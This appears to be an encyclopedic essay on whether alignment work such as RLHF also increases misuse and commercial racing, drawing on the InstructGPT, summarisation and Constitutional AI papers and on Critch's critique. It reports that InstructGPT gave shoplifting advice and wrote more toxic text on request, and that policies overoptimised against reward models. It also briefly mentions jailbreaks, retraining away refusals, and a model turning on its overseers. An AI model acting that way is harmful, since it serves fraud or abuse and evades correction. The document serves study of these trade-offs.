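# Does alignment research that makes AI more useful also increase misuse and commercial racing?

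## Two effects of making AI do what its operators want

A language model that reliably follows instructions can turn a nurse's rough notes into a usable draft of a care plan, but it can also draft a letter in the style of a bank for a fraudster. Some of the techniques that make models this reliable came from alignment research, the branch of AI safety that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Critics, including several safety researchers, argue that these techniques cause harm by giving malicious users a better tool and by making AI products more profitable, which attracts investment and leads companies to race one another. Defenders dispute particular steps in that argument, or accept them but think the work's benefits outweigh the harm.

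### Alignment with an operator

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Paul Christiano defined an AI system as aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. This definition fits the dispute best. He compared such a system to a human assistant who is doing their best. The assistant may buy apples for someone who prefers oranges and still count as aligned, because the definition covers motives but not knowledge or skill. It also leaves out ethics, since Christiano set alignment apart from "the problem of figuring out which thing is right", so a system can be fully aligned with a fraudster. He called the definition extremely imprecise because neither "trying" nor "what the operator wants" has an obvious meaning for a neural network. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, he used the longer name "intent alignment" and said he worried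 about a system that works at cross purposes to humanity, for example by making paperclips when people want to flourish.

An operator here is whoever directs the system, whether that is the company that developed it, a business that builds a product on it, or the person typing. Anthropic uses the word more narrowly in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, where operators are businesses that build on its programming interface and end users are a separate group. These parties' wishes can conflict, and a developer can settle some conflicts in advance. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training, and the document's hard constraints include a ban on helping with biological weapons. A model that follows this ban puts its developer's wishes above those of users who want such help.

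Whom a system is aligned with therefore matters as much as how well it is aligned. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, call the group whose goals the system shares its "alignment target". People outside the target have no protection, because the system gives their aims no weight. If the target included every being with a moral claim, alignment would no longer by definition imply a risk of misuse. Whether it raises that risk in practice then depends on the particular techniques and who gets to apply them.

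### Helpfulness training and harmlessness training

The best-known of these techniques is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. It usually relies on a second model, called a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to predict which of two outputs people prefer by giving that output a higher score. What the raters should prefer depends on their instructions, not on the procedure.

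Helpfulness training usually means training a model to follow instructions and complete tasks well, while harmlessness training teaches it to refuse or deflect harmful requests. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected separate data for each. One group of paid workers asked the model for help with text tasks, such as answering questions or editing documents, and at each turn chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. The other group tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply, which the researchers treated as the one to avoid.

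Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on one did much worse than chance when tested on the other. An example from *Safe RLHF* (2023), in which annotators ranked pairs of answers separately for each quality, shows why. When a model was asked how to become a serial killer, one of its two answers was more complete and better organised, so it should rank higher on helpfulness and lower on harmlessness.

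More recently, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 reward models on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both. On one set of test questions that deserved an answer, models trained only on harmlessness data preferred the answer to a refusal only about 6% of the time. Switching off the neurons most active on harmlessness data lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 points on average and slightly raised accuracy on helpfulness tasks. Nearly half of the neurons the researchers linked to either goal served both. All 54 models were small by current standards, and Bai and colleagues had found that the conflict between the two goals shrinks in larger reward models, so it may be weaker in commercial systems.

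Helpful-only models, which are trained to be helpful but not harmless, are easier to misuse. Laboratories often keep them for internal testing. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) sampled 256 replies to each of 64 prompts designed to elicit harmful content and used another model to score the harm from 0 to 4. The helpful-only model's score rose during training, while the scores of models also trained to be harmless fell. The paper warns that the absolute scores might be poorly calibrated. It also reports that the helpful-only model declined on a related measure, likely because it was becoming more willing to help with dangerous tasks, such as making anthrax.

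Helpfulness training alone does not distinguish between good and bad users because it rewards a good answer regardless of who asks. It improves both a nurse's care plan and a fraudster's letter. Harmlessness training teaches the model to treat these requests differently, but the model can use only what is in the conversation, and a request for a letter about a suspended account could just as easily come from a bank as from a fraudster.

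### From reliability to misuse

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Critics argue that alignment techniques make misuse easier by making a model's behaviour predictable. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that without any alignment, catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard, because nobody can carry out a plan with an unreliable tool. They are writing about artificial general intelligence, hypothetical AI that surpasses people at virtually all intellectual work, but they add that the same trade-off may hold in milder form for present systems.

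For misuse to increase, this reliability must also be useful to people with bad intentions, and it probably is. Bai and colleagues saw a "very legitimate concern" that their methods could serve censorship, fraud and misinformation, and reported that systems trained only to be helpful become easier to use for harm. Harmlessness training counteracts this, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a model without enough helpfulness training would be much less dangerous even if it had never been trained to refuse anything.

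A malicious user also needs access to a model, and the kind of access determines what they can do. Anyone who can type to a model can attempt a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around its refusals. Someone who can retrain the model through a company's interface can use techniques like RLHF to overwrite some of what the company taught it. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and retrain, gives every user nearly as much control over it as its designer has.

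Published alignment methods can also enable misuse, because a group with its own model can read how a laboratory made a system obedient and do the same for its own purposes. *Constitutional AI* is unusually direct about this, stating that its methods "make it easier to train pernicious systems". Bai and colleagues also point out that anyone who can optimise a model for harmlessness can reverse the objective and optimise it for harm. A company's refusals and monitoring do not prevent this kind of misuse, since the attacker does not use the company's product.

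The last step, from assistance to harm, depends much on the crime. A convincing letter is a large part of what a fraudster needs, but someone trying to make biological weapons also needs laboratory skill and equipment, which a chatbot cannot provide. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite two studies from 2024 that found no significant difference between attack plans made using only the internet and plans made using a language model as well. But they also cite company reports from 2025 that models had begun to help.

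### From reliability to racing

The argument about racing has the same first step but doesn't require a malicious user. If the model serves the nurse well, her hospital has a reason to pay for it. Bai and colleagues expected their aligned models to be more user-friendly and easier to deploy than the raw ones, and saw "little reason to deploy" models without such training. In the discussion of Christiano's post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), one critic added that the same kind of training gives developers finer control over a chatbot, including the power to stop it from saying controversial things, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. If he is right, harmlessness training also helps sell products, so it adds to commercial racing even though it works against misuse.

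Better products bring revenue, and the prospect of revenue brings investment. Critics' main example is ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in 2022. Investment pays for more computing power and researchers, which can help a company build more capable systems sooner. When safety research increases general capability or commercial value as a side effect, the gain is called a capability externality. AI Safety Book's teaching text *Safety and General Capabilities* warns researchers to watch for such side effects and to choose work that advances safety more than it advances capability.

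Speed alone leaves less time to find a system's flaws before the next one arrives. When developers race, they speed up or take more risk because they fear that rivals will get ahead, so they also cut back on testing they would otherwise have thought necessary. A lone developer with a very profitable product might move quickly and still be careful, because the loss of care depends on competition or the fear of it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung treat strong competition between firms or states as an incentive to reckless development that raises the risk of both misuse and loss of control.

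They also describe a commercial pressure that connects the two arguments. Companies profit from aligning a model closely with its users, because users will pay more for it, but doing so can weaken measures against misuse. Companies also have commercial reasons to prevent misuse, which brings bad publicity, legal liability and the threat of regulation.

Developers can also become careless without rivals. Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety measure has made an activity safer, as a driver might go faster with better brakes. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mention a version of this in AI, where techniques that work well but not reliably enough could give developers a false impression of safety.

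### What a defender can deny

A defender of this research can dispute four claims: that the technique made AI much more useful, that it would not have been invented anyway, that faster development is harmful, and that the harms exceed the risk the work removed.

How much usefulness alignment research adds depends on what the aligned model is compared with. Researchers once expected an alignment tax, meaning that aligning a system would reduce its capability or require extra money or time. Bai and colleagues found such a loss of capability in models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. But after RLHF, their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better on standard language tasks without worked examples and equally well with them, a result called a negative alignment tax or alignment bonus. They presented this as good news and as evidence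 that developers had no reason to leave the training out. A critic can cite the same result as a capability externality. But to show how much RLHF added, the critic needs to compare it with the next best technique rather than with the raw model. Christiano argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. One critic replied that RLHF is more flexible and that enough good examples would have been much harder to produce. If Christiano is right, RLHF added little usefulness beyond what imitation would have provided, which greatly weakens the arguments that it increased misuse and racing.

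The claim about invention concerns the counterfactual effect of a piece of work, which is the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it. Companies want products that follow instructions, so they have every reason to pay for the research themselves. Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer, calls safety work that companies fund in their own commercial interest market-supplied safety. If companies would soon have developed RLHF unaided, the safety researchers who got there early bear little blame for what followed. But as a commenter on Christiano's post pointed out, this defence also reduces their credit, because work that was coming anyway can't have done any good either. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters". If so, the researchers deserve some credit but also some blame, because an earlier start brings forward investment as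 well as safety research. Anyone defending the work therefore has to explain why the early start helped safety more than it helped everything else.

Some people doubt that faster AI progress is harmful. They argue that holding back progress or deployment builds up an overhang, unused potential that may later be released abruptly. On this view, without RLHF, capable models would have seemed unimpressive because they were awkward to use. People would have underestimated them until somebody found a way to make them useful, and the change would then have come faster, with less time to adapt. One reader of the post objected that people could use the delay to agree not to rush ahead afterwards. So the disagreement is largely about whether anyone would have used the time well. It bears mainly on racing, since gradual progress does little to help victims of misuse such as fraud.

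Someone can accept all of this and still think the work was worth it. In the same discussion, a critic argued that RLHF's side effects made it harmful on balance if it would not have been developed anyway. Christiano answered that most things have some bad effects, and that the size of the harms has to be weighed against the benefits. The benefit alignment research aims for is a lower risk that powerful systems will pursue their own aims against human wishes. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung regard both that danger and the misuse of aligned systems as potentially catastrophic, but they don't think reducing one always increases the other by the same amount. Some partial forms of alignment might do little to prevent an AI takeover while making misuse considerably easier. Research on robustness, which tries to keep a model's behaviour stable when users give it unfamiliar or hostile inputs, doesn't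 help misusers as directly. Each technique therefore has to be judged separately, by comparing reported frauds with estimates of a catastrophe that has not happened.

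## Learning from human preferences as safety research, 2015 to 2020

Christiano first wrote about training AI systems on human evaluations in 2015, and he began to try it in 2017 after joining OpenAI full-time. He later gave his reasons in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, then train it to produce highly rated actions. The alternatives he had in mind included writing down human values as a formula.

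He expected a simple version of this to run into difficulties and perhaps fail completely. People often can't tell what an action will lead to, and a model might behave well under supervision and then turn on its overseers too quickly for anyone to respond. In his interview on the AXRP podcast, he said that the possibility of failing at alignment made the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation.

Researchers proposed ways to overcome these difficulties. In iterated amplification, a person uses AI assistants to work through the parts of a hard question, a new model learns to match the assisted answers, and the process repeats with better assistants. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. Both methods need a model that can learn from feedback that is slow and expensive to collect. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers Christiano talked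 to thought such learning was impractical, so they took little interest in what would go wrong once it worked. He built RLHF partly to change their minds and partly because nobody could build amplification or debate without it.

For the first project, Christiano considered having a program supply the judgements, but his manager, Dario Amodei, convinced him that using real people would make a more compelling demonstration. Christiano then planned a version for language models by mid-2018 and a prototype of amplification by the end of that year, but later estimated that both schedules were about 2.5 times too optimistic. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017 and wanted to work on debate next, started a larger team that finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team, which refined the method until it seemed "production-ready".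 Some members then began applying it to OpenAI's products, which led to the instruction-following model InstructGPT. Others worked on simple tasks where people needed AI help with the parts. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

He wrote this history in 2023, when he was defending the work against critics, but the papers from the time support it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) connected their method to concerns about AI systems whose objectives differ from human values, and wrote that overcoming the difficulty of specifying goals would "greatly expand the possible impact" of the technology. The project had both safety and usefulness as stated aims from its first paper.

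### How RLHF works

RLHF now usually means the procedure that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) to train models to summarise Reddit posts. It begins with a language model already trained to imitate human-written summaries. Researchers call the model they are training the "policy".

First, the researchers collect comparisons. A paid labeller reads a post and two summaries of it, then picks the better summary. The summaries come from several sources, including the current policy, the starting model and the person who wrote the post.

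Second, they fit a reward model to these choices. Let r(x, y) be the score that the reward model gives to summary y of post x. If the labeller preferred summary a to summary b, the reward model's error on that comparison is

loss = −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns the difference between the two scores into the predicted probability that a person would prefer a. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss over all comparisons.

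Suppose the reward model scores summary a at 1.2 and summary b at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that the labeller will choose a. The loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37, if the labeller chooses a, and −log 0.31, or about 1.17, if the labeller chooses b. The correction to the scores is more than twice as strong when the labeller chooses b. The prediction depends only on the difference, so scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same result. Because this leaves the zero point arbitrary, Stiennon and colleagues set the average score of the human-written summaries to 0.

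Third, the policy learns by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which an algorithm makes well-rewarded outputs more likely. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the average of

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes summary y when given post x, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model writes it. The second term penalizes the policy for drifting away from the starting model, and the researchers choose the penalty's strength, β. Averaged over the policy's own summaries, the penalty equals β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

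The penalty matters because the reward model was trained on only certain kinds of summary and may score a strange one too highly. Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy has become three times as likely as the starting model to write summary a. The penalty is 0.1 × log 3, or about 0.11, which lowers the reward from 1.2 to 1.09. If the policy is a thousand times as likely as the starting model to write an odd summary with a score of 1.5, the penalty is about 0.69 and the reward falls to 0.81. The penalty also discourages the policy from giving the same kind of answer every time.

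### Simulated robots and Atari games

The 2017 experiments used an earlier version of this procedure, without language or a penalty for drift. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The reward model scored each moment, added up the scores in each clip and predicted the person's choice with the same logistic formula. The researchers compared this formula to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. They assumed that people would answer at random 10% of the time. Feedback, reward modelling and reinforcement learning ran at the same time, so people kept judging the system's latest behaviour.

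On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons per task performed nearly as well as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the true score. On one task, human feedback clearly beat the same amount of perfectly accurate artificial feedback, apparently because the researchers had asked people to prefer a robot that stood upright. These results are somewhat fragile because each human-feedback curve came from a single run and one of the researchers supplied the feedback for two of the tasks.

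The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the system learned a good deal on most of them and sometimes matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning. It beat ordinary reinforcement learning in the driving game Enduro because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars. In Qbert it never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

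The researchers also taught the system tasks that had no ready-made score. A simulated one-legged robot could do backflips and land upright each time after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. A person can recognise a backflip at once but would find it hard to write a formula that rewarded one. The task was a small example of what Christiano wanted from alignment, because people knew what they wanted but couldn't specify it.

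The main objection to the approach had been its cost, and the experiments largely overcame that objection. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. Cheap feedback made research on amplification and debate more feasible, and also made the method more attractive for commercial use.

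In one test, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, and the reward model learned only part of the goal, a failure that mattered for safety. In Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. The researchers addressed this by continuing to ask people for feedback as the system's behaviour changed.

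### Summaries that people preferred

OpenAI's 2019 project on language models had shown that a model's output depends heavily on whose preferences it learns. Its models mostly copied sentences from the text they were summarising. The labellers liked these summaries, but the researchers thought them fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their labellers closely, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked their judgements throughout. Their labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another.

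The team collected 64,832 comparisons and trained models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Labellers then compared each model's summaries with the summaries people had written of their own posts. They preferred the smaller RLHF model's summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. The RLHF models also wrote good summaries of news articles, although they had trained only on Reddit posts.

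Part of the improvement came from length, because RLHF led the models to write longer summaries. After correcting for length, people preferred the models' summaries to the human ones about five percentage points less often, but they still preferred the larger model's about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of that model's advantage over imitation learning.

This is strong evidence that RLHF produced better summaries than imitating ordinary Reddit users did. It is weaker evidence on Christiano's later claim that imitating good examples works nearly as well as RLHF. To test that, the researchers would have needed to spend a similar amount on carefully written summaries and train a model to imitate them. They said this was too expensive, as the comparisons alone had taken thousands of hours of labellers' time. They still expected reward modelling to work better on tasks where good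 examples take great skill or time to produce.

The study also measured what happens when a policy is optimised too strongly against a reward model. Using an earlier version of the reward model, the researchers trained a series of policies with different penalties for drifting from the starting model. With mild optimisation, people liked the summaries more. With stronger optimisation, the reward model predicted further gains, but people liked the summaries less, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. Christiano had wanted to build RLHF partly to study its weaknesses, and this was a weakness that researchers could measure and reproduce.

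Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they were motivated mainly by the potential benefits of aligning machine learning with its designers' preferences, both in existing applications and in more capable future systems. But they also warned that a malicious developer could use human feedback to make a model more persuasive, to make people dependent on it, or to produce large amounts of abuse aimed at particular individuals, and they saw "few obvious solutions" for preventing such misuse.

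### Critch's objection

Two months later, the safety researcher Andrew Critch argued that this kind of work did little for safety. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), he rated ten fields by how much new contributions would help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. He gave preference learning, the field that includes RLHF, 1 out of 10, tied for the lowest score. Research on making AI systems' reasoning understandable got 8. He called the scores entirely subjective, and he still recommended the 2017 paper for its educational value.

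His first reason was that companies already wanted preference learning. Advertisers had always needed to know what people like, and he expected companies to use the research mainly to model consumers "just well enough" to sell them products and advertisements. He thought the field was hardly neglected in 2020 and wouldn't be neglected at all by 2030.

He also thought that progress in alignment would bring powerful systems into use sooner, leaving less time to agree on international AI treaties. Alignment research usually concerned one person and one AI system, but he expected the hardest dangers to come from many people and many systems interacting. He wanted safety researchers to look for technical ways to meet demands that society would later make of AI companies, such as fairness. A company has more trouble claiming that a demand is impossible to meet once a solution exists.

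The first two reasons conflict, since work that companies would soon have done anyway can't have sped up AI by much. In the comments, Critch was milder about the other lowest-rated field, research on keeping AI systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions. He said he wasn't asking people to fear that such research would speed up AI, only that it did little directly for humanity's long-term future. On that reading, he was mostly objecting to how safety researchers spent their time.

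The two OpenAI papers give some support to his claim about companies. Both cite earlier work by other groups on learning from human preferences, and Stiennon and colleagues took their penalty for drift from a 2019 paper on dialogue. But this earlier work doesn't show how soon anyone else would have made the method work on large language models, and Christiano's recollection of widespread scepticism before 2017 suggests that his team made it happen sooner.

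Christiano questioned Critch's picture of how companies decide when to release a product. In that picture, a company releases an AI system as soon as it reaches a set level of reliability, say 95%, so better research brings the release forward but customers still get a system that is 95% reliable. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, so research that makes reliability easier to achieve also makes the released product more reliable. Critch replied that reliability outweighs other qualities so heavily in these decisions that progress mostly "just moves deployment-day a bit earlier". Neither offered data on actual releases.

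Christiano also defended the basic case for alignment, arguing that if developers can better control what their systems are trying to do, those systems are less likely to do things nobody wants. He added that individuals, firms and governments could all use aligned systems, which might help people negotiate agreements. Critch answered that giving everyone a more powerful assistant doesn't automatically make society healthier, and could hasten a destructive outcome. He wanted systems whose fairness and benefits outsiders could see for themselves, because he thought people would otherwise fight over what the systems were doing.

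Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued that preference learning could serve Critch's goal. Laws and public demands use vague words such as "fair", which engineers can't put directly into a program. But people can judge which behaviours count as fair, and developers can train a system on those judgements. Shah expected that within a decade this approach could help ensure, for example, that language systems almost never deceive people into thinking they are human.

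A commenter called Nisan doubted that the market would supply enough alignment. Nisan would have accepted Critch's view if passing a company's internal review and not immediately provoking lawsuits meant that a product was aligned well enough to avoid catastrophe, but thought alignment was harder than that. Companies have good reason to fix faults that customers notice, but less reason to look for faults in behaviour that customers like. OpenAI's 2019 project had already produced a harmless example, in which the labellers were happy with copied sentences and only the researchers thought something was wrong.

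## Instruction-following models and their measured usefulness, 2021 to 2022

By 2020, researchers had used RLHF to train language models that wrote summaries people liked. Businesses that pay for a language model also want advertisements, stories, answers and code, and it wasn't clear whether the same alignment training would improve all of these or make some worse. In broader tests by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2021 and 2022, people strongly preferred the aligned models, and the losses in other abilities were mostly small or avoidable in large models.

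### An assistant made with a prompt

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, called an AI aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. This is stricter than Christiano's definition, since a harmless assistant will politely refuse to help someone build a bomb. Their first method involved no training. They put 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before the user's text. The assistant in these conversations was always polite, helpful and accurate. Because language models tend to continue a text in the same style, the model answered the user as that assistant would.

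Askell and colleagues measured the alignment tax by giving models of very different sizes the same tests with and without this prompt. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt made small models significantly worse, apparently by confusing them, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters wrote noticeably better code. On Lambada, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered accuracy at every size, though formatting the questions differently changed the scores far more. The researchers warned that more intensive alignment methods might still reduce performance.

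The prompt also made the larger models less harmful, although the assistant in the invented conversations never refused anything. Larger models produced more toxic text than smaller ones without the prompt. The prompt reduced toxicity, and when the models had to continue a toxic passage, the largest ones improved most.

Askell and colleagues also compared learning from preferences with learning by imitation, which bears on Christiano's claim that imitating good examples works nearly as well as RLHF. On tasks where answers vary in quality, such as summarisation, models trained on comparisons were much better at picking out the better answer than models trained only to imitate good ones. The two methods did about equally well where an answer is simply right or wrong, such as whether code passes its tests. Much of what people want from an assistant has no single right answer, so the result counts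 against Christiano's claim. However, the experiments measured how well models recognise good answers, not how well they write them.

### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

OpenAI sold access to GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, through a programming interface (API). GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of web pages, so it often treated an instruction as text to continue. In one example that researchers picked to show the problem, someone asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, and it wrote three more story ideas instead.

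*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a family of models trained to follow instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. It chose people who did well on a screening test, which measured how often they agreed with the researchers about which passages were sensitive and which answers were better, and how well they answered delicate requests themselves.

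The contractors wrote good replies to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. For each of about 33,000 other prompts, they ranked four to nine of the models' replies from best to worst. Each ranking gave the reward model a comparison for every pair of replies, so a ranking of nine gave it 36. Finally, the model was trained by reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts, with the same kind of penalty for drift that Stiennon and colleagues had used for summaries.

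Most of the prompts in the last two stages came from OpenAI's customers. They had been trying an earlier version of InstructGPT since early 2021, and OpenAI had notified them that it might train on what they typed. The product therefore supplied data for the research that improved it. The earlier version was trained only by imitation, so OpenAI could offer customers an instruction-following model without RLHF, which supports the case made by RLHF's defenders.

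The researchers told the contractors to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, and to do the reverse in the final evaluations. InstructGPT was therefore trained to be helpful, with hardly any training to be harmless. Ouyang and colleagues explained that teaching the model to refuse requests would have required difficult design decisions, because whether a text is harmful depends on how it is used. For instance, someone might want toxic sentences to train a filter that detects them.

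The researchers also acknowledged that the model had learned their own wishes, along with those of the contractors they instructed and the customers whose prompts they used. A customer's interests can differ from those of the people who use its product. The researchers gave the example of a business that wants its users to spend as long as possible on its platform.

### What people preferred

In the main test, which used prompts from customers whose data the models had not trained on, contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's replies to GPT-3's 85% of the time. To give GPT-3 a fairer chance, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for the best introductory text to put before its prompts. GPT-3 did better with the best text they found, but contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. A separate group of contractors, who had produced no training data,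 favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT added invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

Contractors preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which is about 135 times as large. The cost of running a language model rises roughly with its number of parameters, so a company could give customers replies they liked better at a small fraction of the cost.

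These comparisons also test RLHF against imitation more directly. InstructGPT won about 73% of its comparisons with a 175-billion-parameter model that had only been trained to imitate the contractors' replies. Reinforcement learning therefore improved the replies considerably, at least in the judgment of people like those who trained the model. The test somewhat favors RLHF, which also used tens of thousands of extra rankings. OpenAI might have narrowed the gap by paying the contractors to write more replies instead.

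Other groups were already training models to follow instructions without RLHF, using collections of academic language tasks. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on two of these collections, FLAN and T0, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. The researchers attributed this to the choice of tasks, because academics favour tasks that a computer can score. Such tasks, including classification and question answering, made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. So other researchers would probably have produced instruction-following models anyway, but OpenAI's access to customers gave it an advantage in making ones customers liked.

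### The losses and how OpenAI reduced them

RLHF at first made GPT-3 worse at several standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues treated this alignment tax as a safety problem, because developers might choose a less aligned model if it did better on tasks they cared about. Their remedy was to keep reminding the model of its original training. During reinforcement learning they mixed in text from the data that GPT-3 had first learned from, and trained the model to maximise

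average of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))] + γ × average of log π(z).

The first part is the reward with its penalty for drift. In the second part, z is a passage of the original text and π(z) is the probability the model gives it, so the model scores higher if it still predicts ordinary writing well. The number γ sets the weight of this second part. The researchers also tried the simpler remedy of raising the penalty for drift, but even 100 times the usual penalty did not restore the lost scores, and it made the replies worse as measured by the reward model.

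The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when they saw no worked examples. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | GPT-3 | Imitation only | RLHF without original text | RLHF with original text (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag: choosing a sensible continuation (% correct) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| SQuAD v2: questions about a passage (overlap with the right answer) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
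| DROP: questions that require reasoning over a passage (overlap with the right answer) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English (similarity to a reference translation) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

The remedy worked well on three of the four tests and turned a loss on HellaSwag into a gain. It did little for DROP in this setting, although with worked examples InstructGPT scored 33.3, close to GPT-3's 35.3. The imitation-only model's scores also fell on every test in the table, so using imitation instead of RLHF would not have avoided the losses.

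### The price of tuning

Ouyang and colleagues measured computing work in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for a whole day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. Training GPT-3 had taken 3,640 of these units. Teaching the largest model to imitate the contractors took 4.9, and its RLHF training took 60. Together, tuning needed

(4.9 + 60) / 3,640 ≈ 0.018,

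or about 1.8% of the computing work that went into GPT-3. Imitation alone needed about 0.13%. These figures leave out the contractors' pay and the researchers' experiments, but the researchers reported that the total, including both, was still only a fraction of what GPT-3 had cost.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (2022) concluded that, for the tasks OpenAI's customers brought, spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones. This gave companies a financial reason to pay for alignment, but it also meant that RLHF, as a side effect, improved capabilities at unusually low cost. Low-cost tuning doesn't necessarily discourage companies from building larger models, because a company that has trained one can make it much more attractive with less than 2% more computing, which raises the return on having trained it.

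### A model that is offensive on request

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that "making language models better at following user intentions also makes them easier to misuse". They thought their models might make it easier to produce convincing misinformation and hateful or abusive text. They wrote that the models' greatest limitation was perhaps that in most cases they followed an instruction even if doing so could cause harm in the real world.

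One of their experiments measured this by having the models finish 5,000 sentences, many of which began offensively. The researchers sometimes gave no further instruction, sometimes asked for a polite and respectful ending, and sometimes asked for the most biased and offensive language possible. A program called Perspective API scored the endings for toxicity, with higher scores for more toxic text. The table gives the average scores for the 175-billion-parameter models.

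| Model | No instruction | Asked to be respectful | Asked to be offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.285 |
| Imitation only | 0.211 | 0.199 | 0.256 |
| InstructGPT | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction, InstructGPT was about as toxic as GPT-3. Its training mainly made it responsive to what the user wanted. When the request changed from polite text to offensive text, GPT-3's toxicity score rose by 0.052 and InstructGPT's rose by 0.204, about four times as much. The effect was larger at 6 billion parameters, where InstructGPT scored 0.512 on the offensive request and GPT-3 scored 0.261. At 1.3 billion parameters, the two models differed very little.

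When the researchers asked for offensive text, the imitation-only model was no more toxic than GPT-3, which suggests that the reinforcement-learning stage made InstructGPT so compliant. But contractors read a sample of the endings that the models wrote with no instruction or with an instruction to be respectful, and found that the imitation-only model's endings fitted the preceding text least well. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this model was writing very short or garbled text, which would also keep its toxicity low. The contractors didn't judge any endings written under the offensive instruction, so the evidence for that condition comes entirely from the scoring program.

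The experiment shows that training a model to follow instructions better also makes it better at following bad ones. It doesn't show how much harm results, since people can already write offensive sentences themselves. In an example closer to practical help, the researchers asked both models how to steal from a grocery shop without getting caught. GPT-3 produced a list of other questions, some of them on unrelated matters, while InstructGPT gave advice. Alignment training had removed an accidental protection, because GPT-3 was unhelpful only through failing to treat the prompt as a request for an answer, not through refusing.

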